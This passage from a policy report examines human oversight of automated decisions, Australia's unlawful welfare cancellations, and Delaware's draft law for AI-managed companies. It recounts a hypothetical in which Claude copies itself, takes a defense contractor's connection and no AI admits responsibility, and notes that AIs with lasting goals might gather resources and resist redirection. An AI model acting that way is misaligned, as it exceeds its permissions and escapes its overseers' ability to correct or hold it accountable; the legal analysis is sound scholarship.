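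| Qazi and colleagues (2025) | 44 doctors in Pakistan with training in AI | Diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which for half of the doctors contained planted errors in three cases | They scored 73% with the flawed advice and 85% with sound advice |

The Dutch result is evidence against the idea that people find computers uniquely persuasive. Officials may also defer to a human expert, so replacing the software with a human adviser would not necessarily make the final decision more independent. However, the civil servants may have been more skeptical because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, partly with the help of an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

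The European Commission's experiment is the most relevant to Article 14, because it tested whether professionals would stop a discriminatory system, one of the things lawmakers hope oversight will do. The Pakistani study is small and comes from medicine, but it suggests that training alone won't solve the problem. All the doctors had completed a course on using AI, and the flawed advice still lowered their scores.

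### Deciding what the human is for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a common mistake in these laws the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislature worries that software lacks judgment or compassion, so it adds a person who has them and assumes the combination will have the strengths of both. But the combination can also fail in new ways. For example, a person who rarely has to intervene may lose the skill to do so.

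Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that a human might play. Five of them show why a law should specify which it has in mind, because they require very different amounts of human time:

| Role of the human | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Enough time, skill and information to notice them |
| Respecting the dignity of the person affected | A real opportunity for that person to be heard |
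| Being accountable | A named official, who might spend only seconds on the case |
| Slowing the process down | Any step that causes a delay |
| Keeping people employed | Paid hours, whether or not the work is useful |

If a law only requires "human involvement", an agency can choose the cheapest role for the official, which is usually accountability, meaning that the official takes the blame for decisions the software makes. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators should design the whole system of people and software, as they do for railroads and nuclear reactors. They take no side on whether people or machines should decide, and they disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms.

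Even a conscientious reviewer can make decisions less accurate. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

In a hypothetical example, the software is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer catches half of those errors. Review then reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about one in a hundred correct decisions. If the software's error rate falls to 0.2% and the reviewer still catches half of the errors, the limit falls to about one in a thousand. Better software therefore weakens the case for human review as a way to catch errors, but it does not affect the argument that a person who may lose their income should be able to explain themselves to another person.

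### How review could work better

Human review has worked in at least one demanding public agency. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who answer calls about possible child abuse decide which families to investigate, with help from a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault once caused the system to show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to overrule it. Besides the score, the workers had what the caller had told them and could look up the family's records.

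The Polish clerks and the Allegheny workers both had the power to overrule a computer, so formal authority does not explain the difference. Time and independent information probably explain more of it, but the two tasks are too different to draw a firm conclusion.

The way software presents its advice also affects how much people rely on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting a recommendation, for example by having them decide before seeing the computer's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the computer's reasoning did. Participants disliked the designs that helped them most, so an agency under pressure to clear a backlog might soon drop such designs.

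Disagreeing with the software should also not create extra work. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 people, Beck and colleagues found that participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to correct any error they flagged. Many agencies also make disagreeing more work by asking officials to give reasons for overruling the software but not for following it.

An agency can also test its reviewers. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to check that screeners are paying attention. A benefits agency could add invented cases with known errors and measure how many its officials catch. This would be much better evidence of real review than a signature or a minimum time, and it would expose an official who waited two minutes before approving each case. Green's proposal would require an agency to present such evidence that its form of oversight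 works, and then get public approval, before using the software.

### When Australia changed "must" to "may"

Australia's automated benefits decisions show that a person can take part in every case without making the decision the law requires. Between 2015 and 2019, the Robodebt program used averaged income data to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that removing people from the process was a key factor in the harm.

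A separate system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalizes job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory tasks. In its final stage, a first failure costs them one week's payment and a second costs two weeks' payment. After a third, the government cancels the payment, and the person must wait four weeks and apply again. At the lowest rate the Commonwealth Ombudsman lists, four weeks' payments come to about A$1,430.

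Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse for the third failure. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", after which officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. It might not be if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment but arrived later the same day.

Nobody changed the software, so when an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment immediately. The official had judged the excuse, but nobody had considered whether to cancel the payment. This happened to 964 people before the government paused these cancellations in July 2024.

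The employment department thought the amendment would only bring the law into line with existing practice. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood how the software worked, and the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, asked about the removal of "must" but accepted the department's assurance that nothing would need to change. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, and after the pause the system automatically cancelled another 45 people's payments under a related rule.

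The agencies kept automating this step because they had not noticed that it was supposed to be a decision. Saving officials' time does not explain the failure, since spending 30 minutes on each of the 964 cases would have added 482 hours of work over 27 months, about an eighth of one full-time job.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. It recommended that the department not resume them until its software and procedures complied with the law. It also recommended that both agencies train their staff in using discretion and keep checking that the system was lawful, and that the department's head establish the digital protections for job seekers that Parliament had required in 2022. The Ombudsman can only recommend such changes.

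It did not say that a person must make every decision of this kind. Australian law lets the department's head use computer programs to make decisions, and the courts have not settled whether software may exercise discretion. The Ombudsman advises agencies to avoid automating discretion until they have independent legal advice.

The employment department (DEWR) went further in *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), promising that human decision-makers would consider each job seeker's circumstances, including domestic violence and the risk of homelessness, before anyone reduced or cancelled a payment. The government also set aside money for compensation. Cancellations were still on hold that December, 17 months after the first pause. Few private companies could suspend a central part of their business for so long, but job seekers had no other agency to go to, and those who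 kept their payments had no reason to look for one.

Wong and Mitchell report in *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* that welfare advocates wanted the government to scrap the whole framework. An official at the last stage can prevent an unfair cancellation, but private employment services firms make many of the earlier decisions that put a person at risk of one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the oversight of those firms in a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

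## Company directors and Delaware's plan for AI-run companies

The rules for insurers and public agencies require a person to make particular decisions, such as denying a claim or cancelling a payment, while company law determines who may run a whole organization. Delaware's company law matters most in the United States because more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are legally based there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). The state requires a corporation's directors to be people, but it does not require this of every kind of company. State officials want to test a new kind that an AI would have to manage.

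### Human directors

Shareholders elect a corporation's directors, who appoint its chief executive and decide major questions such as whether to sell the company. Section 141(b) of Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being, so neither an AI nor another company can serve on the board.

The rule requires very little human time, because one director is enough and the law sets no minimum number of hours. A professional director who works 100,000 minutes a year and spends ten hours on each company could serve on 166 boards. A company that decided 100,000 cases a year would pay for about a third of a second of her time per case, which costs 1.2 cents at $2 a minute, the rate in the earlier invented example.

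A human director can dismiss an AI manager, so she has more power than an insurer's doctor who signs denials. But she has little reason to do so if the AI earns more for the shareholders than a person would. A board can also agree to follow software. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, announced that it had put an algorithm called VITAL on its board. Hong Kong law did not recognize VITAL as a director, so the human directors agreed to make only investments that the algorithm supported.

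### How far a board may rely on AI

Directors owe the corporation two fiduciary duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and the duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company instead of for themselves. Under a presumption called the business judgment rule, judges seldom second-guess an honest, informed decision that turns out badly. *AI In The C-Suite* explains that the rule also encourages directors to make decisions freely.

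In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale too quickly. They had approved it at a two-hour meeting, relying mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, and none of them had read the merger agreement. The next year, Delaware's legislature let corporations adopt charter terms that protect directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. If a board approved an AI's plan in ten minutes, a court might therefore block the plan, but directors who acted in good faith would rarely have to pay damages.

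A charter can't waive the duty of loyalty, which includes a good-faith effort to monitor the company. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the same court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. The directors of an AI-run corporation would also need a way to learn about serious failures, although software could write most of the reports.

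Directors may delegate the running of the company if they keep authority over it. In Grimes v. Donald (1996), a chief executive's contract promised him a large payment if the board unreasonably interfered with his management. The Delaware Supreme Court accepted this as ordinary delegation because the directors could still overrule him if they thought it worth the cost. By that reasoning, a board could let an AI set prices, hire staff and choose suppliers, as long as the directors could take those decisions back.

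Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, on reports from its officers and employees, or on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. The statute describes the expert as a "person", so an AI probably does not qualify. But the company's finance chief could present an AI's forecast as her own report, and the board could rely on that report.

### Companies without members

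A limited liability company (LLC) does not need a board. Its owners, called members, sign an operating agreement on how to run it. Delaware lets the agreement remove managers' fiduciary duties, but not the duty to perform a contract in good faith.

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that this flexibility could put software in sole control of a company. His method has four steps:

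1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular algorithm decides.
3. She transfers money or other assets to the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

The company is already a legal person, so it could own property and make contracts while the agreement tied its actions to the algorithm's output. The algorithm would not need to be a legal person itself.

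Under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern thought the operating agreement could override this rule. As a fallback, he suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either.

Matthew Scherer disagreed in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), arguing that courts should not read these statutes as giving software a route to legal personality that no legislature intended. The 90-day period supports his view, because it seems intended to give a company time to find a new member or close. Delaware's LLC law also dissolves a company that has lost its last member unless someone acts to continue it.

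In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, a law professor then at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading but considered it dangerous. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, because the police would have nobody to arrest. He also argued that competition between states for charters, the legal documents that create companies, would make it almost impossible to ban control by algorithms. A company can move its legal home by filing paperwork while keeping its offices and customers where they are, so a state that imposed a ban would lose fees to a state that didn't. States also rarely know who controls the companies they charter, so they would struggle to enforce a ban.

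New Jersey's experience supports the argument about competition. The state was the leading home of large American corporations until 1913, when Governor Woodrow Wilson signed laws that restricted mergers and holding companies. Corporations turned to Delaware, which had modeled its law on New Jersey's earlier, looser one. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions a few years later but never won the business back.

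Congress could overcome this competition by setting a national rule. It has tried to address the problem of detection. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury which people owned or controlled them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

It is still unclear how far current law lets an AI run a company. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) cites a 2023 essay in *Science* in which Nay argued that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a clinic's plan for an AI-run LLC that would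 generate inventions, and acknowledges that the LLC's legality is uncertain because laws differ between jurisdictions.

This dispute matters little for competition with human-run firms, because an AI-run LLC with one human owner who files its tax forms saves almost as much on labor as one with no members. Quinn describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment in AI management. The shop did not need a new kind of company to let an AI agent called Luna choose its stock, set its prices and hire its employees.

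### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware began planning its sandbox for AI agents in 2025. When legislators passed a resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law, Patibanda-Sanchez told AI companies that "if you're building something game-changing, Delaware is where you want to be," Delaware News reported. The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated June 2, 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

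| Subject | Main provision in the draft |
|---|---|
| Management | An AI agent runs the company "without routine human supervision or intervention" |
| Ownership | The company has exactly one member, which cannot be another AIC |
| Capital | The member must keep the company adequately funded |
| Records | The AI documents every action in a signed record |
| Excluded business | Banking |
| Duration | Each test lasts up to 24 months and the sandbox lasts 30 months |
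| Annual tax | $1,000 |

Elsewhere, the draft allows an individual to own an AIC, but only an organization formed in Delaware may enter the sandbox, so for now each AIC would need another company as its owner. The owner must keep the records of a test for at least two years after the test ends.

The capital rule has several parts. An AIC must be able to continue in business and pay its debts on time, and it must have sufficient capital for what it does. It must also hold a minimum amount of cash, which the secretary of state sets, and satisfy

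total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital.

Liabilities include contingent ones, such as a lawsuit the company may lose. Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and an AIC has $400,000 in assets, including $100,000 in cash. It owes suppliers $250,000 and must count $60,000 for a lawsuit. The minimum and the liabilities add up to $410,000, so the owner must contribute slightly more than $10,000.

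Ten voting members would decide who may enter the sandbox. Four of them would be the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two AI specialists, and the secretary of state would appoint the other two. The group would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court.

If the AI manager stops working, the owner must run the company and appoint another AI within 30 days. If the company goes 30 days without an AI manager, a creditor or the state can ask a court to dissolve it. This rule is the opposite of a human-decision mandate, because it prevents the owner from permanently putting a person in charge.

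An applicant may ask for exemptions from Delaware's licensing requirements and other rules. But the agency that enforces a rule must agree to the exemption, and its refusal is final. A profession that controlled the agency could therefore veto exemptions, a power Utah's medical board did not have over that state's pilot programs.

Read literally, the draft also prevents an AIC from serving individual customers. An AIC may test its service only with a "counterparty," which must be an entity, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. An AIC could therefore do another company's accounts but not treat a patient or handle someone's divorce. Legislators may not intend this, since the draft also requires AICs to tell counterparties how to make consumer protection complaints.

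### What the liability shield would protect

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the sandbox to test an autonomous business with a liability shield. He compared the shield to that of an ordinary LLC, whose owners are not automatically responsible for its debts. But such an LLC already provides that protection without a special capital test, a log of every action or an expiry date.

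The draft would also give an AIC's owner some additional protection. An injured person sometimes tries to make a company's owner pay by arguing that the company was only the owner's instrument or agent. The draft would block such claims if they rest solely on those grounds and the AIC was adequately funded when it acted. It would also make clear that an AI may lawfully manage the company.

The owner would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or a willful violation of law, and for letting the company do business that the owner knew, or should have known, fell outside its stated purpose. The draft defines "willful" unusually broadly to include violations the person should have recognized, which is closer to carelessness than to deliberate lawbreaking.

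Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questioned whether an AIC would provide the intended protection. Jenkins objects that nobody should want to shield the owners of "Skynet," the murderous AI in the Terminator films.

The capital rule is one reason to doubt that the liability shield would protect an AIC's owner. The draft requires the owner to contribute whatever is needed to keep the company adequately funded, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Suppose an AIC with $1 million in assets and no debts causes $5 million of harm. An injured person could argue that the owner owes at least another $4 million, while the owner would argue that it can lose only what it has invested. A court would have to decide which provision prevails.

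The draft also leaves owners liable under other laws for their own conduct, so a customer could sue an owner for choosing or testing the AI carelessly. Courts outside Delaware might create further problems because they have little experience with companies managed by software. In some states, the law is still unsettled even for the series LLC, an older form that divides one company into separately liable parts.

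A claim against an AIC could be easier to prove than one against a chatbot developer. OpenAI told the court in the Nippon Life case that ChatGPT cannot have knowledge or intent. Under the draft, courts would presume that an AIC's software knows what it can derive from its training and intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, criticized the shield as too generous and inadequately justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The shield could give AI-run firms a clear advantage, because a doctor or lawyer who works through an LLC usually remains personally liable for her own malpractice, while an AI manager has no house or savings to lose. According to The D&O Diary's *Brave New World*, the plan also arguably poses a new challenge for directors' and officers' insurance,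 since no human directors or officers would make an AIC's ordinary decisions.

### Would the companies otherwise move offshore?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban on autonomous companies would fail because, if the United States gives them no accountable way to operate, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that courts can't reach. They prefer companies that officials can observe and shut down. Their argument resembles LoPucki's about competition, but they use it as a reason to welcome AI-run companies.

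The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the official who would run the program and the founder whose firm is helping to build it wrote the essay. The state also has a financial interest. Spotlight Delaware reports that taxes and fees on companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of Delaware's revenue, and that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new kind of company as a "huge benefit" to the state's finances. If 100,000 AICs formed, their annual tax would raise $100 million, about 5% of what Delaware now collects from companies.

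Online gambling suggests that the offshore argument is partly right. In 2006 Congress banned gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets. PartyGaming, one of the largest offshore companies, stopped serving Americans, but PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker continued until prosecutors charged their founders in 2011. Offshore suppliers still needed customers' money, which gave the United States some control over them. An anonymous AI service paid in cryptocurrency would be harder to stop, but large American businesses might refuse to deal with a supplier they could not sue.

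Other countries are also competing to host these companies. In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill to create a category for AI-operated companies, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026). But Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, reports that the bill requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, so an investor who wanted protection from an AI's debts would prefer Delaware's draft. Despite these requirements, experts in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) criticized the bill as an unprecedented leap into the unknown that could make Argentina a laboratory for impunity.

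Congress could also stop Delaware's plan. On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents about it, including safety assessments and details of industry involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The law professor Mark Roe argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that the state's main rival in company law was the federal government, because Congress can override Delaware's laws. Comer's inquiry is a modest example of that threat, though he will lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of the House in January.

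Quinn reported on November 19 that the plan was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill would impose a tax, three fifths of the members elected to each house would have to approve it. Quinn also raises concerns about transparency, since many records that AICs give to regulators would be exempt from the state's public records law.

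### Arguments for and against AI directors

Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could make an AI a legal person once it has self-awareness, agency and intelligence of its own. The AI could then serve as a director, officer or partner instead of being a company's property. This would be a much bigger change than Delaware's plan, because an AIC gives legal personality to the company, not to its software.

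Supporters of AI directors point out that software doesn't get tired and might be less biased than people. Bite-Sized Business Law's *Sergio Alberto Gramitto Ricci on Inviting Artificially Intelligent Directors into the Boardroom* discusses the advantages and risks. In his earlier work, Gramitto Ricci compared such software with enslaved people who managed businesses in ancient Rome. Roman owners could give an enslaved manager a fund called a peculium, and creditors could often claim no more than its value. An AIC's capital would serve a similar purpose.

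Opponents argue that personal consequences restrain human directors. A director who approves a fraud may lose her savings, reputation or freedom, while an AI might continue as before. Loyalty is another problem, because an AI could favor the company that built it, for example by buying more of that company's computing services. A human director with the same conflict would have to disclose it and might have to leave the decision to others.

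Werbach argues in *Agents, Inc* that existing tort, contract and agency law can't close this accountability gap alone. Courts need ways to determine who is responsible and whether an agent had authority to act, and victims need someone with money to pay them.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp, to meet these needs. The paper opens with a story set in 2030, in which Claude offers to improve a user's slow internet connection. The user accepts, and Claude creates 17 copies of itself, which work with several other AI systems. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the AIs no longer exist and none admits responsibility, so investigators can't easily tell which one to blame, or even how many there were.

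An A-corp would have human owners but AI managers. It could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name. Its owners would give the top AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no action would legally count as the company's without that certificate. The manager could give other AIs limited permissions, such as spending up to $500. Anyone harmed by an action could trace it to the A-corp and then to its human owners.

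Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AIs directly. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve any goal, and the A-corp would own both, so a court could deter the AI by taking them away. Managers would also have a reason to check that the AIs they hired shared their goals, because a disloyal one might waste the A-corp's assets. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money, and the better organized ones would survive.

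Deterrence of this kind depends on the AI's goals. An AI that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to avoid a fine next year. An AI with lasting goals would respond better to fines, but it would also have more reason to accumulate resources and resist people who wanted to redirect it.

The survival of the best organized A-corps is also a form of the selection that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Competition could produce AI-run firms that obey the law and still take markets from human-run firms. Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to their proposal. They also argue that voluntary adoption will not be enough. This is a problem for Delaware's plan, because businesses could keep using AI agents through ordinary companies.

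### When one state's law can undo another's

American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company is incorporated to its internal affairs, such as who manages it and what they owe its owners. A Delaware company can have all its offices in Pennsylvania without following Pennsylvania's rules on management. In 2018 California required public companies headquartered there to have women on their boards, even if they were incorporated elsewhere. A state court struck the law down in 2022 because it discriminated by sex. A rule requiring human managers would avoid that objection, but companies could still argue that it intrudes on the authority of the state where they are incorporated.

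Bank lending shows how quickly one permissive state can undermine the others. In the 1970s the First National Bank of Omaha offered credit cards to people in Minnesota. Its home state, Nebraska, allowed interest of 18% on balances under $1,000, while Minnesota's limit was 12%. Marquette National Bank, a Minnesota competitor that charged 12% plus a $10 annual fee, sued to make the Omaha bank obey Minnesota's limit.

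The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the Omaha bank in 1978. It held that the National Bank Act lets a nationally chartered bank charge customers in other states the interest rate its home state allows. The justices recognized that the rule would weaken states' limits on interest but left it to Congress to change the law.

Citibank was losing money on credit cards under New York's interest limits while inflation was high. In 1980 South Dakota removed its cap on interest and, at Citibank's request, passed the invitation that federal law then required before an out-of-state banking company could open a bank there. New York loosened its own limits later that year, but Citibank still moved its card business to Sioux Falls. In 1981 Delaware also removed its limits and offered lower taxes on large bank profits. Under the original law, each bank it attracted had to bring at least 100 jobs.

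Minnesota did not repeal its limit, but its residents could now borrow from banks exempt from it. Minnesota banks could complain, as Marquette had, that this put them at a disadvantage. If a similar rule applied to human-decision mandates, human-run firms in strict states might lobby for repeal, because the mandate would raise their costs without restraining competitors elsewhere.

Professional licensing usually follows the customer instead:

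| Question | Law that usually applies | What one permissive state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who may manage a company? | The chartering state's | Let its AI-run companies operate from other states |
| How much interest may a national bank charge? | The bank's home state's | Let its banks lend nationwide at its rates |
| Who may treat a patient online? | The patient's state's | Change the rule for patients within its borders |
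| Can an injured bystander claim damages? | Usually the law where the injury happened | Offer the company's owner some protection |

An AIC could therefore have a valid Delaware charter and still break Pennsylvania law by treating patients there, even if Delaware had waived its own medical licensing rules. Rules based on the customer's location work best when the state can punish someone within its reach, as California did with lawyers who shared fees with Arizona firms. But most work requires no license, so a human-run software or logistics company in Pennsylvania could face AI-run competitors from Delaware without this protection.

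States can also give up some control by agreement. About 40 states belong to a nursing compact that lets a nurse with a multistate license from her home state treat patients in the others, although she must follow the rules of the patient's state. Under a similar compact for AI, one permissive state could license AI to work in every state that had joined.

Congress could go further and apply the bank rule to professional services. If a provider's home state decided whether AI could practice, an AI therapist based in Utah could treat patients in Illinois even if Illinois did not repeal its ban.
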